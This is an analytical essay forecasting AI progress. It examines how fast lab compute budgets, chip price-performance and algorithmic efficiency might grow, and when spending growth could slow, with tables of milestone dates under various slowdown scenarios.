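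The time it takes to build data centers and chip factories may start to matter more over the next two years. The largest known AI data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. If the record kept doubling every seven months, it would reach about 6 million by January 2028, but Meta's Hyperion should have only 3.7 million by then. Another company could still announce a larger one. New chip factories are harder to speed up, and Dean's forecast for *AI 2027* also expected the supply of silicon wafers to hold back growth after 2027.

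### Taking a larger share of the world's chips

A leading lab can keep adding compute while the industry slows if it takes over chips that others were using. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which has the capacity of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. The deal gave Anthropic a large amount of compute without adding to the world's total.

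Josh You of Epoch AI worked out in May 2026 how long this could continue, in the scenario where OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute. If they quadruple it every year while the world's total triples, their share after *t* years is:

20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

It doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% in just under five, in early 2031.

More recent data put that date earlier. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold in the past year. If the two labs still quadruple their compute every year, their share of that capacity doubles in 1.6 years and reaches 80% in the summer of 2029.

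Other labs are competing for the same chips. Epoch AI's median estimates for the five best-equipped labs (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI) add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or about 38% of the chips in operation. If all five increased their share by a third each year, they would together hold 80% by mid-2028. Competition also makes gaining share more expensive. The hourly price of AI chips rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May.

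Once the labs' share stops rising, their compute can grow only as fast as the industry's. For both to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to buy four times as much computing power each year. Chips improve 1.49-fold a year per dollar, so spending would have to grow by a factor of:

4 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 2.7

If the industry spends $1 trillion in 2027, keeping the leading labs' compute growing fourfold a year would require spending $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7.2 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, which is about a sixth of the world's current annual output. Growth at this rate therefore probably ends between 2028 and 2031, unless AI transforms the economy first. Nesov expects funding to reach its limit in about 2029, which is within this range.

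At that point, the labs' compute would still grow faster than hardware improves, because the largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. Combined with better chips, this is enough for the computing power they buy to grow 2.5-fold a year. Compute growth would slow to the hardware rate only after budgets stopped rising. But 70% growth cannot last long either. It would take the industry's capital spending from $1 trillion in 2027 to $14 trillion in 2032, or about an eighth of the world's current output.

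### The case that spending keeps rising

At the end of 2026, the leading labs' budgets show few signs of levelling off. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Its compute spending has been growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold.

Revenue has grown even faster, so customers can pay for more of the chips. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August. It grew 3.1-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and its pace in 2026 was equivalent to 7.5-fold a year. The totals are approximate, partly because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

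Some of that growth would continue even if AI stopped improving, because many potential customers have not yet adopted existing models. You and Bye estimate that if the two companies' revenue passed $300 billion a year by August 2027 and progress then froze, AI would still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry. A disappointing new model would therefore not stop investment on its own.

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which build most of the data centers, are also spending much more than they did in 2025. Fitzgerald (2026) calculated in *Follow the CAPEX* that they made over $210 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to invest $720–740 billion in the whole year, up from the roughly $640 billion they planned in January. If their total grew 70% from about $250 billion in 2024, it reached roughly $425 billion in 2025, and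 the current plan for 2026 is another increase of about 70%.

The chip designer Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone want to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing systems for frontier labs by 2028. OpenAI expects its data centers to draw at least 10 gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. If the figure is 12 gigawatts, its power capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year, only slightly slower than before.

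Long construction times also make a sudden stop in 2027 less likely. If investors refused to pay for any new data centers from January 2027, those already under construction could keep opening until late 2028. Investors might cancel some, but a half-built data center earns nothing, so its owners have a strong reason to finish it.

### Signs of strain

Most of the cloud companies can no longer pay for all this construction out of current income. Five companies plan up to $828 billion of capital spending in 2026, including $88 billion at SpaceX, which now owns xAI. All of them except Microsoft spent more on operations and investments in the third quarter than they took in (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). Worries about this spending contributed to a fall in technology shares that erased more than $1 trillion on October 30.

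The companies' plans also imply a pause in spending growth. The four that Fitzgerald tracks had invested $515 billion by the end of September, which leaves $205–225 billion of their 2026 plans for the last quarter. That is about what they invested in the third quarter, when their investment rose 22% from the second. But one flat quarter is weak evidence. Microsoft lowered its plan by $5 billion because suppliers delivered data center capacity late, so it would have spent more if it could.

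In April, banks including Evercore and Bank of America forecast that AI-related capital spending would reach $1 trillion in 2027. That would be only about a fifth more than the five companies' plans for 2026. Several companies have raised their plans since the forecast, so it probably understates growth.

OpenAI shows the clearest signs of trouble. According to Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026), its revenue has stayed at an annual rate of about $50 billion for two months, 20% below its target. It has cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised only about $11 billion by November 6, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. With about $130 billion in reserve, it could continue at that rate for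 roughly three years, so its finances alone are unlikely to force a halt in 2027 but could do so around the end of the decade.

Even before these problems, OpenAI's 2025 projections showed its spending on research compute levelling off in 2027 or 2028, according to *Trends in economic inputs to AI*.

Some of OpenAI's lost growth has gone to competitors. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about $17 billion, 1.7 times OpenAI's, and Google has been gaining customers too. A customer who switches labs still needs chips, so OpenAI's difficulties are weak evidence about total demand. Stalled revenue at both OpenAI and Anthropic would be much stronger evidence of a coming slowdown.

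Epoch AI found hints that growth in sales of computing power has fallen further below 2.5-fold a year, but they are not statistically significant. Any slowdown may also partly reflect buyers waiting for Nvidia's next generation of chips. Overall, the evidence makes a halt in 2027 unlikely. Budget growth is more likely than not to slow before 2030, unless AI begins to add trillions of dollars a year to the economy.

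### How arrival dates change with the start date

At the rates used in earlier sections, developers gain 1.08 OOMs a year before the slowdown. Afterwards, they gain 0.62 a year if algorithmic progress is unaffected, or 0.26 under proportional slowing. The table shows when they would reach milestones at three distances, measured from December 2026. Where a cell has two dates, the later one assumes proportional slowing.

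| Slowdown begins at the start of | 3 OOMs away | 6 OOMs away | 12 OOMs away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2031 or 2038 | 2036 or 2049 | 2046 or 2072 |
| 2029 | 2030 or 2032 | 2035 or 2043 | 2044 or 2066 |
| 2032 | 2029 | 2032 or 2034 | 2042 or 2057 |
| No slowdown | 2029 | 2032 | 2038 |

Delaying the start of the slowdown from 2027 to 2032 brings the 6-OOM milestone forward by less than four years if algorithmic progress is unaffected, but by more than 15 years if it slows proportionally. Forecasters who expect proportional slowing therefore need a more precise estimate of when budgets will level off than those who think algorithms hardly depend on compute.

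A forecaster who is unsure of the start date can weight the possibilities, for example 20% for 2027, 50% for 2029 and 30% for 2032. With those weights, the average arrival date for the 6-OOM milestone is late 2034 if algorithms are unaffected and early 2042 under proportional slowing. The individual dates in the second case vary widely, from 2034 to 2049.

The weights should also depend on the distance to the milestone. Spending is most likely to stall in 2027 if AI proves less useful than investors hoped, in which case AGI is probably further away than it seemed. If spending is still rising fast in 2032, AI must be earning enormous sums, and AGI is probably close or has already arrived. The forecast should therefore pair early slowdowns mostly with the distant milestones in the table and late slowdowns mostly with the near ones. Treating the slowdown date and the distance to the milestone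 as independent gives too little weight to both very early and very late AGI dates.

A financial crisis could cut off money for AI even while the technology was improving quickly. A deliberate slowdown, such as one imposed by a treaty that limits training, would have a political cause, so forecasters could not predict its date from revenue or construction times.

### A gradual decline or a crash

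In the table, growth drops to the hardware rate on a single day. In practice, lead times and the limit on labs' shares would make it fall gradually, and growth in sales of computing power has already slowed since 2023.

For milestones that arrive after the decline is over, a forecaster can treat the decline as a sudden drop at its midpoint. If growth in OOMs per year fell steadily from the start of 2027 to the end of 2030, developers would have gained as many OOMs by the end as if it had dropped suddenly at the start of 2029. The 6-OOM milestone would still arrive in 2035 or 2043. Milestones reached during the decline would come slightly later than under a sudden drop, because growth starts to weaken earlier.

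A crash followed by a recovery would delay the 6-OOM milestone much less than a permanent slowdown. Suppose investors lose confidence and compute grows only at the hardware rate in 2028 and 2029, then returns to its old pace. The milestone would arrive in spring 2033 if algorithms are unaffected, or in early 2034 under proportional slowing. If growth never recovered, the dates would be late 2035 and 2046. The delay from a temporary crash would be even shorter if labs made up for the lost years.

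Chips would also remain usable if the companies using them went bankrupt. If Anthropic stopped paying for the Google chips that lenders have financed, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale. Another lab could then rent or buy the chips, perhaps at a much lower price, which would give it more compute for the same budget.

The recovery would take longer if the crash also stopped the construction of power plants and chip factories. A new advanced factory takes four to five years, so if manufacturers cancelled their plans in 2028 and revived them in 2030, the extra chips would not arrive until about 2034. Funding could return within months, but labs would have to compete for chips from existing factories.

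## How fast compute would grow on flat budgets

Most of the dates above assume that training compute would grow 1.4-fold a year once budgets stopped rising. That figure is an estimate of how fast hardware price-performance improves, and others range from about 1.3 to 1.5. Compute could also grow faster than price-performance for a few years, as labs found ways to get more of it from the same budget.

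### Estimates of price-performance

*Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gives Epoch AI's lowest estimate, a factor of about 1.3 per year. The estimate covers leading data center chips up to 2024, before Blackwell chips became dominant. Epoch AI priced each chip at one eighth of the price of a complete eight-chip server, so the estimate includes the cost of networking and other server parts. It adjusted for inflation using a producer price index for the data industry.

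Nesov's figure of 1.39 is another Epoch estimate, in inflation-adjusted dollars. It is close to the 1.42-fold yearly gain he calculated in *Slowdown After 2028* for complete training systems between 2024 and 2026.

The newest estimate, 1.49, is the sales-weighted trend from 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI based it on 24 chips from six companies, left out server costs, and adjusted for consumer price inflation. Without that adjustment the rate is 1.45, which is the better figure for a budget that stays fixed in cash terms as prices rise.

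This trend covers only three years and is sensitive to its starting point. Between the first and last quarters in Epoch's data, computing power per dollar rose 2.5-fold, or only 1.40-fold a year. The fitted trend is steeper because that figure dipped after the first quarter, as H100s took a larger share of spending. Epoch also values Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturers, which makes them look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer.

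*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues at MIT, 2026) covers a much longer period, with data on 102 Nvidia data center chips released from 2007 to 2025. Computing power per dollar grew 1.41-fold a year before adjusting for inflation and about 1.44-fold after. Among the best chips of each year, growth was a few percentage points lower because their prices rose faster.

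For a forecast that runs into the 2030s or 2040s, the long record deserves more weight than one jump between chip generations, and that record supports a central figure of about 1.4. The table applies Epoch's three estimates to the milestone 6 OOMs away, assuming budgets level off at the end of 2028.

| Compute growth per year | Time to grow tenfold | Delay if algorithms are unaffected | Delay under proportional slowing |
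|---|---|---|---|
| 1.30-fold | 8.8 years | 2.9 years | 15 years |
| 1.39-fold | 7.0 years | 2.6 years | 11 years |
| 1.49-fold | 5.8 years | 2.3 years | 9 years |

The choice of estimate changes the delay by about seven months if algorithms keep improving at their old pace, and by more than six years if their progress slows proportionally.

### Flat purchases still enlarge the stock of chips

A company that spends the same amount on chips every year keeps using the chips it bought before. Suppose its purchases of computing power have been growing 2.5-fold a year, the industry's pace since 2024 according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Each chip works for five years and is then scrapped. When the budget stops rising, the computing power bought each year grows only 1.4-fold:

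| Year | Computing power bought | Total in use | Growth of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year of rising budgets | 100 | 165 | 2.5-fold |
| 1 | 140 | 302 | 1.8-fold |
| 2 | 196 | 492 | 1.6-fold |
| 3 | 274 | 750 | 1.5-fold |
| 4 | 384 | 1,095 | 1.5-fold |
| 5 | 538 | 1,532 | 1.4-fold |

Growth in the company's total computing power takes five years to slow to the hardware rate. By then the total is 9.3 times its starting size, compared with 5.4 times if it had grown 1.4-fold a year from the start. The company then has 1.7 times as much computing power as the simple calculation gives, equal to 1.6 years of growth at the hardware rate. With a three-year hardware lifetime, it would have 1.4 times as much, equal to about one year of growth.

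The same lag appears in the industry's figures. Growth in quarterly sales dropped sharply after 2023, but the total stock still grew about 3.3-fold a year on average from 2022, according to Epoch AI, and its growth has only recently slowed to 2.6-fold a year.

Labs that rent chips benefit less directly. They pay for every chip they use, old or new, so a flat rental budget buys more compute only if rents fall. A growing stock of chips would tend to lower rents, especially for older chips. But older chips are slower and often in different buildings from the new ones, so they are more useful for experiments and serving customers than for one very large training run.

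### Getting more from the same money

Nvidia charges far more for its chips than they cost to make. If competition forced its prices down, a flat budget would buy more compute. Nesov estimated that chip makers' profits account for at most about 60% of the cost of a training system. Removing them would cut 2.8 years from the roughly 22 in his projection. According to a later comment in the same discussion, Nvidia's margin is only about a quarter of the cost of a data center, which would reduce the saving to about ten months. Google, which designs its own chips, already avoids most of this markup.

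If margins fell before budgets levelled off, labs would get the extra compute during the boom, and the slowdown afterwards would be sharper by comparison.

Reusing data centers offers a smaller saving. Nesov imagined a company that spends $200 billion every two years, $140 billion of it on computing hardware and $60 billion on buildings, power and cooling. Once new chips no longer need more power or different cooling than the old ones, the company could put them in its existing data centers and spend the whole $200 billion on hardware, which would buy 1.4 times as much.

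A lab could also move chips from serving customers to research. OpenAI used about half its compute for research in 2025, so moving the rest would only double its research compute, and the company would lose the revenue that pays for the chips. A partial shift is more realistic, perhaps for a few months before an important model.

Less precise arithmetic is probably easier to exploit. Chips store each number in a fixed count of bits, and halving the count usually doubles the number of operations per second. Epoch's figure of 1.49 excludes this gain because Epoch multiplies operations by bits, so a chip that does twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones scores the same on both. A lab that moves from 16 bits to 8 therefore gets about two extra years of hardware-rate growth, provided the model learns equally well. The lab could perhaps repeat the gain at 4 bits, but only four halvings separate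 16 bits from one, and Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that such improvements can continue.

### The length of training runs

Training time for the largest language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, but it is approaching the practical limit of about nine months. Epoch's 90% interval for reaching that limit is August 2025 to September 2029.

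The limit exists because chips and algorithms keep improving. A developer who needs a model by a certain date can start early and train for longer, or start late with better technology. In a simple version of this trade-off, the best length is:

length in years = 1 ÷ (ln *a* + ln *h*)

Here *a* is the yearly gain from algorithms, *h* is the yearly gain in price-performance, and ln is the natural logarithm. If algorithms improve threefold a year and price-performance improves 1.35-fold, the result is 8.6 months, which matches Epoch's median.

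Once training runs stop getting longer, compute growth could slow from fourfold a year to about 2.9-fold even before budgets level off, unless developers add chips faster. The hardware rate would not change, because it does not include gains from longer runs.

But a general slowdown would raise the limit. If algorithms improved only 1.3-fold a year and price-performance 1.4-fold, waiting would bring less benefit, and the best length for a training run would rise to about 20 months. The largest run could then use 2.3 times as much compute on the same chips. Nesov also expected runs to lengthen once training systems grew more slowly. The longer run would leave less compute for everything else, so the lab's total research compute would not rise.

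### Memory and useful output

Counts of arithmetic operations can misstate how much work chips do, because chips often wait for data from memory when a model generates text. This affects training too, since reinforcement learning requires models to generate enormous numbers of attempts at tasks.

In November 2026, Epoch AI's Jason Li reported in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold, while its raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold. (*Inference* means running a trained model.) Li's measure of capacity, introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Each unit of raw computing power therefore produced about 1.8 times as much useful output as a year before.

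If that gain recurred every year, output on a flat budget would grow about 2.6-fold a year instead of 1.49-fold. One year of data is a poor basis for that forecast, and the gain may have been a single jump because buyers were moving to more powerful chips that year. The gain also applies to running agents, so it would speed up generating attempts in reinforcement learning much more than pre-training.

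The long-term record for memory is much less encouraging. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that *memory bandwidth* (the rate at which data moves between a chip and its memory) per dollar grew only 7.8% a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes 31 years. Their analysis leaves out better links between chips, which may explain part of the difference between their result and Li's. Memory is also scarce now. TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, reported in July that Nvidia was reducing the memory in its next systems to keep shipments on schedule.

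### Why growth could fall below the trend

Chips improve partly because companies spend more each year on developing them. In the discussion of *Slowdown After 2028*, one participant argued that flat spending on chips would also flatten the research budgets of Nvidia and its suppliers, and that efficiency gains might then fall almost to zero. Hardware progress would then depend on growth in investment, as algorithmic progress does under proportional slowing.

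Nesov replied that chip research takes many years to improve hardware. Spending from 2022 to 2030 could therefore keep hardware improving well into the 2030s. Greenblatt expected unusually fast gains until 2030 for this reason. Sales of phones and other devices could also pay for some of the research on smaller transistors. None of this guarantees 1.4-fold growth for two decades. At 1.2-fold growth, the 6-OOM milestone would arrive in late 2035 if algorithmic progress were unaffected, but in 2056 if it slowed proportionally.

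Another participant estimated the long-run rate from its parts. Computing power per unit of chip area has grown about 1.35-fold a year, with 1.25-fold from denser transistors and 1.1-fold from better design. The participant expected this to slow to 1.25-fold through 2045 if AGI did not arrive first. Cheaper manufacturing would add about 5% a year, and a gradual fall in Nvidia's margin would provide a one-time fourfold gain. Together these give about 1.4-fold a year, or 1.3-fold without the fall in margin. But if the margin is a quarter of a data center's cost, even eliminating it could not produce a fourfold gain.

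Compute prices can also rise. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found in May that demand for AI-generated text appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, and in November Epoch AI's *AI chips* still described demand as exceeding supply. A 30% price rise, like the one in chip rents in early 2026, would cancel about nine months of hardware progress for a lab on a flat budget. The shortage would probably ease if every lab stopped raising its budget, but not if only one lab stopped while its competitors kept raising theirs.

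### The estimate of 1.56

One reply to Nesov started from the supply of chips instead of their price. It used the same near-term figures as Dean's forecast for *AI 2027*, then assumed that AI's share of advanced chip production would stop rising. The total area of AI chips produced would grow 1.3-fold a year and the computing power per unit of area 1.2-fold:

1.3 × 1.2 = 1.56

At that rate, compute would take about 17 years to grow another 2,000-fold, compared with Nesov's 22. The commenter was unsure about both inputs and thought each could easily be 1.2, which would make compute grow 1.44-fold a year.

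Nesov doubted that the world's chip supply could determine the size of one company's training system, because that depends on what the company can afford. He also didn't expect the cost per unit of chip area to fall, because advanced chips are becoming harder to make. If he's right, producing 1.3 times as much chip area each year as the year before requires spending more every year.

Nesov nevertheless reached almost the same rate by letting budgets grow. The largest projects of the dot-com boom around 2000 cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars. By 2025 the biggest technology companies were investing about $80 billion a year, three to four times as much. He applied a similar threefold increase to his $140 billion system and assumed that a company could spend two years' investment on one system, which gave $840 billion for 2050. Spending would then grow a little under 1.1-fold a year, which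 he rounded to 1.1. Multiplying by 1.4 for hardware improvement gives compute growth of about 1.55-fold a year.

The two sides agreed that compute would grow roughly 1.55-fold a year if spending keeps rising slowly. That rate is too high for flat budgets. A budget that stayed constant as a share of the economy would fall in between, with compute growing about 1.44-fold a year if the economy grew 3%. Nesov imagined a painful contraction in the early 2030s, followed by faster growth from a lower level.

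### One-time gains and lasting growth

Most ways of increasing compute faster than hardware improves give only a one-time gain. For each, the table shows how many years compute would take to grow by the same factor at 1.4-fold a year.

| One-time gain | Increase in compute | Equivalent years of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Older chips stay in use for five years | 1.7-fold | 1.6 |
| Chip makers' margins disappear | 1.3- to 2.6-fold | 0.9–2.8 |
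| New chips go into existing buildings | 1.4-fold | 1.1 |
| All compute for customers moves to research | 2-fold | 2.1 |
| Numbers use half as many bits | 2-fold | 2.1 |
| The largest run lasts 20 months instead of 9 | 2.3-fold, for that run only | 2.5 |

No lab is likely to get all of these in full. A plausible combination is the larger stock of chips, the smaller estimate for margins and one halving of bits, which together multiply compute by 4.6. The 6-OOM milestone would then arrive about one year earlier if algorithms were unaffected. Under proportional slowing, the gain would eventually reach 4.5 years, because the extra compute would also speed up experiments.

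Those savings are the same for any milestone, but a lasting change in the growth rate matters more for distant ones. Under proportional slowing, growth of 1.56-fold instead of 1.4-fold would bring the 6-OOM milestone forward by less than four years and a 12-OOM milestone forward by nine years.

The distinction is less clear in the historical data. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that two innovations, hardware for 16-bit arithmetic and *tensor cores* (circuits specialised for the calculations in AI), together raised performance about tenfold, or about 14% a year over the 18 years of their record. Without these gains, computing power per dollar would have grown roughly 1.24-fold a year instead of 1.41-fold. Nesov warned against removing such gains from the trend, since they probably account for much of the long-run fall in the price of computing. A forecaster who uses 1.4 therefore assumes that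 engineers will keep finding new ones, and should add only the gains that the price data leave out, such as those from keeping older chips in use or using numbers with fewer bits.

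## Whether better algorithms depend on more compute

If compute grew only 1.4-fold a year and algorithms kept improving threefold, algorithms would supply about three quarters of further progress. They might not keep improving that fast, for two reasons. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so slower growth in compute could mean fewer discoveries. Some improvements also save more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so their value stops growing when the runs do. Either can happen without the other. A method might be found with few experiments but help only in very large runs, or it might take thousands of failed experiments to find and then work equally well at any size.

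### How fast algorithms have improved

The usual figure of threefold a year comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered results for language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard collections of text, and had enough information to use 231 of the models. A model's *loss* on such a test measures how badly it predicts the next token, so lower is better. Their starting point was the formula from the Chinchilla study:

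loss = floor + P ÷ N^p + Q ÷ D^q

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and P, Q, p and q are constants. The floor is the loss that even a perfect model would have. The researchers then let each parameter and token count for more every year, as though newer models had more parameters and training tokens than they really had. The growth of this adjustment is their estimate of algorithmic progress. They tried about 90 versions of the equation and chose among them mainly by how well each predicted results left out of the fit.

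Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given loss halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold gain each year. The 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months corresponds to yearly gains of 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold. Between 2014 and 2023, the central estimate compounds to a 22,000-fold gain, while the compute used in training grew about a million-fold. They did not observe the 22,000-fold gain directly, because nobody in 2014 trained a language model with as much compute as that comparison would need. They also warned that algorithms improved while compute budgets grew, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

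Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, showed how this method of estimating algorithmic progress can be biased. The method assumes that every lab has equally good algorithms in any given year, but some labs are ahead, and a lab's algorithms may influence how much data it decides to use. The method overestimates progress if labs with better algorithms use less data, and underestimates it if they use more.

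The error could make progress look nine times too fast. The calculation divides by the exponent on data, q, which is about 0.37 in experiments that hold algorithms fixed but only about 0.04 in the 2024 estimate. Applying that correction to the whole estimate would reduce threefold progress a year to 1.13-fold. Whitfill calls this a first pass, and the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

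Newer estimates are mostly higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then assumed a simple relationship with training compute:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

The parameter k measures how much capability a model gains from more compute, and b measures how good its algorithms are. The estimates of k came from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because models in one generation share the same training methods. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, every year.

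Total capability at the frontier rose by 0.55 a year on the same scale. If compute stopped growing and b kept rising at the same rate, capability would still improve slightly more than half as fast as before. But the estimate depends heavily on k. Using one Llama generation gives fourfold progress a year, using another gives twentyfold, and the overall range is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues also assumed that algorithms save the same proportion of compute at every scale, because they had too little data to test this.

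Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review by Anson Ho, gives a best guess of tenfold algorithmic progress a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Ho treats this estimate as tentative because there is too little public data on post-training compute to measure a trend. Across the pre-training estimates in the review, the error bars span 1.1-fold to 300-fold.

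The agreement between estimates is also weaker evidence than it looks. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* gives 3.5-fold, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has guessed about fourfold, and an estimate based on the prices of open models gives threefold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that these figures match partly by coincidence, because they measure different things. For example, making a model cheaper to run lowers its price without reducing the compute needed to train it.

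All these estimates describe years in which compute was growing fast. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that forecasters want to know what would happen if total compute were held constant, but the relevant data are about the past.

### Compute for finding new algorithms

Labs use far more compute to look for improvements than to train the models they release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two Chinese companies that published their accounts before going public.

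| Company | Spending on research compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The remainder went to experiments, model-generated training data, basic research and models that the companies never released. These are shares of spending, and the shares of computation probably differ somewhat, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research in 2025 and $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers, but no public figures divide the research spending between experiments and final runs.

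Because final runs use a small share of research compute, labs could keep scaling them for a while after budgets level off. At OpenAI's ratio, spending on final runs could grow tenfold without any increase in total research compute, enough to sustain fivefold annual growth for 1.4 years. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* similarly projects that labs could keep up fivefold growth for another one to two years by moving compute into training. A lab that moved all its research compute into final runs could train a larger model now, but it would have no chips left for the experiments that improve its later algorithms.

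High spending on experiments does not prove that a lab needs all of them, because a lab with plenty of chips will also run experiments of modest value, which it would drop first in a shortage. Based on interviews and surveys, the AI Futures Project assumes that ten times as much experiment compute makes research about 2.5 times as productive, an elasticity of 0.4. On that assumption, a lab that lost nine tenths of its experiment compute would make discoveries at about 40% of its former speed.

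Small experiments take little compute, but they are useful only if their results carry over to large models. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* identifies such transfer as a key point of dispute about how fast AI could improve its own software. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale" (quoted in Epoch AI's review). Other ideas work only at large scale. Training a model to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, OpenAI's small model of 2019, so a researcher limited to models of that size would have had good reason to abandon the idea.

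### Innovations that needed little compute

The best contrary evidence is in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed 36 pre-training innovations used in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3, two leading open models. He estimated from the original papers how much computation each innovation's experiments took and how powerful the hardware was.

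About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2, or with hardware no more powerful than eight H100 chips. The researchers who invented the transformer used a single machine with eight of Nvidia's P100 chips, and training all the models for their paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total. GPT-3, which is also a transformer, took almost 8,000 times as much. A quarter of the innovations required almost no computation, because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics. Some of these still needed many chips for a short time, to check that they worked on a large system.

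From this, Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But the estimates understate the compute behind each innovation because they leave out failed experiments, earlier work that the innovation built on, and later tests at larger scale, which often use far more compute than the original paper. They also leave out whatever the closed labs have discovered and kept secret.

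Compute requirements are also rising, having grown 2.5-fold a year among innovations that used a significant amount of computation. If the trend continues to 2028, an innovation of this kind will typically take 10²⁴ FLOP and use hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. One such project would still occupy less than a thousandth of the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

A compute shortage would therefore limit how many projects a lab could run long before it ruled out any single one. If experiment compute grows fourfold a year and the compute each project needs grows 2.5-fold, the number of projects a lab can run rises by about 60% a year. If experiment compute grew only 1.4-fold, the number would fall by about 45% a year. This is probably too pessimistic, because researchers run larger experiments partly because the compute is available. With fewer chips, they would stop unpromising experiments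 sooner and look for ideas that take less compute to test.

### Gains that grow with the size of the training run

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They replaced the components of a small modern transformer one at a time with older versions and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. The full set of improvements, including the switch to the transformer from the *LSTM*, an older type of network for processing text, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

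That left most of the factor of 22,000 unexplained. The team at MIT then trained LSTMs and transformers ranging from about 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 29 million, and found that the gap between them widened as the models improved. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. By contrast, an older transformer and a modern one improved with scale at almost the same rate.

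A second gain that grows with scale came from dividing compute better between model size and training text. Developers who followed OpenAI's 2020 advice would have made their models too large and trained them on too little text, which wastes little of the compute in a small run but more of it in a large one. The Chinchilla study corrected this advice in 2022.

Extending these trends to the compute of a notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, gives the following breakdown:

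| Source of the gain | Compute saved |
|---|---|
| Switch from LSTM to the early transformer | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and text | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else in the study | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

Measured in orders of magnitude, the top two rows account for 88% of the total. The total equals 2.1-fold progress a year between 2012 and 2023. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same innovations might have reduced the compute needed by only a factor of 20 over a decade, less than chips improved in that time.

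These findings explain how measurements taken during fast scaling can overstate the algorithmic progress that would continue without it. Suppose nobody had invented anything after the transformer, and labs had only kept training larger ones. Researchers who compared each new model with an LSTM would have found algorithms improving by about 63% a year, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but they would have found no improvement if they had compared it with an earlier transformer.

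The 63% figure assumes that compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the trend for notable models that Gundlach and colleagues used. This implies that the transformer's advantage rises roughly with the 0.35th power of compute. If compute grew 1.4-fold a year instead, the advantage would grow by only about 12% a year. A forecaster who measured 63% while compute was growing quickly and projected it forward would be crediting new ideas with gains that came from larger training runs.

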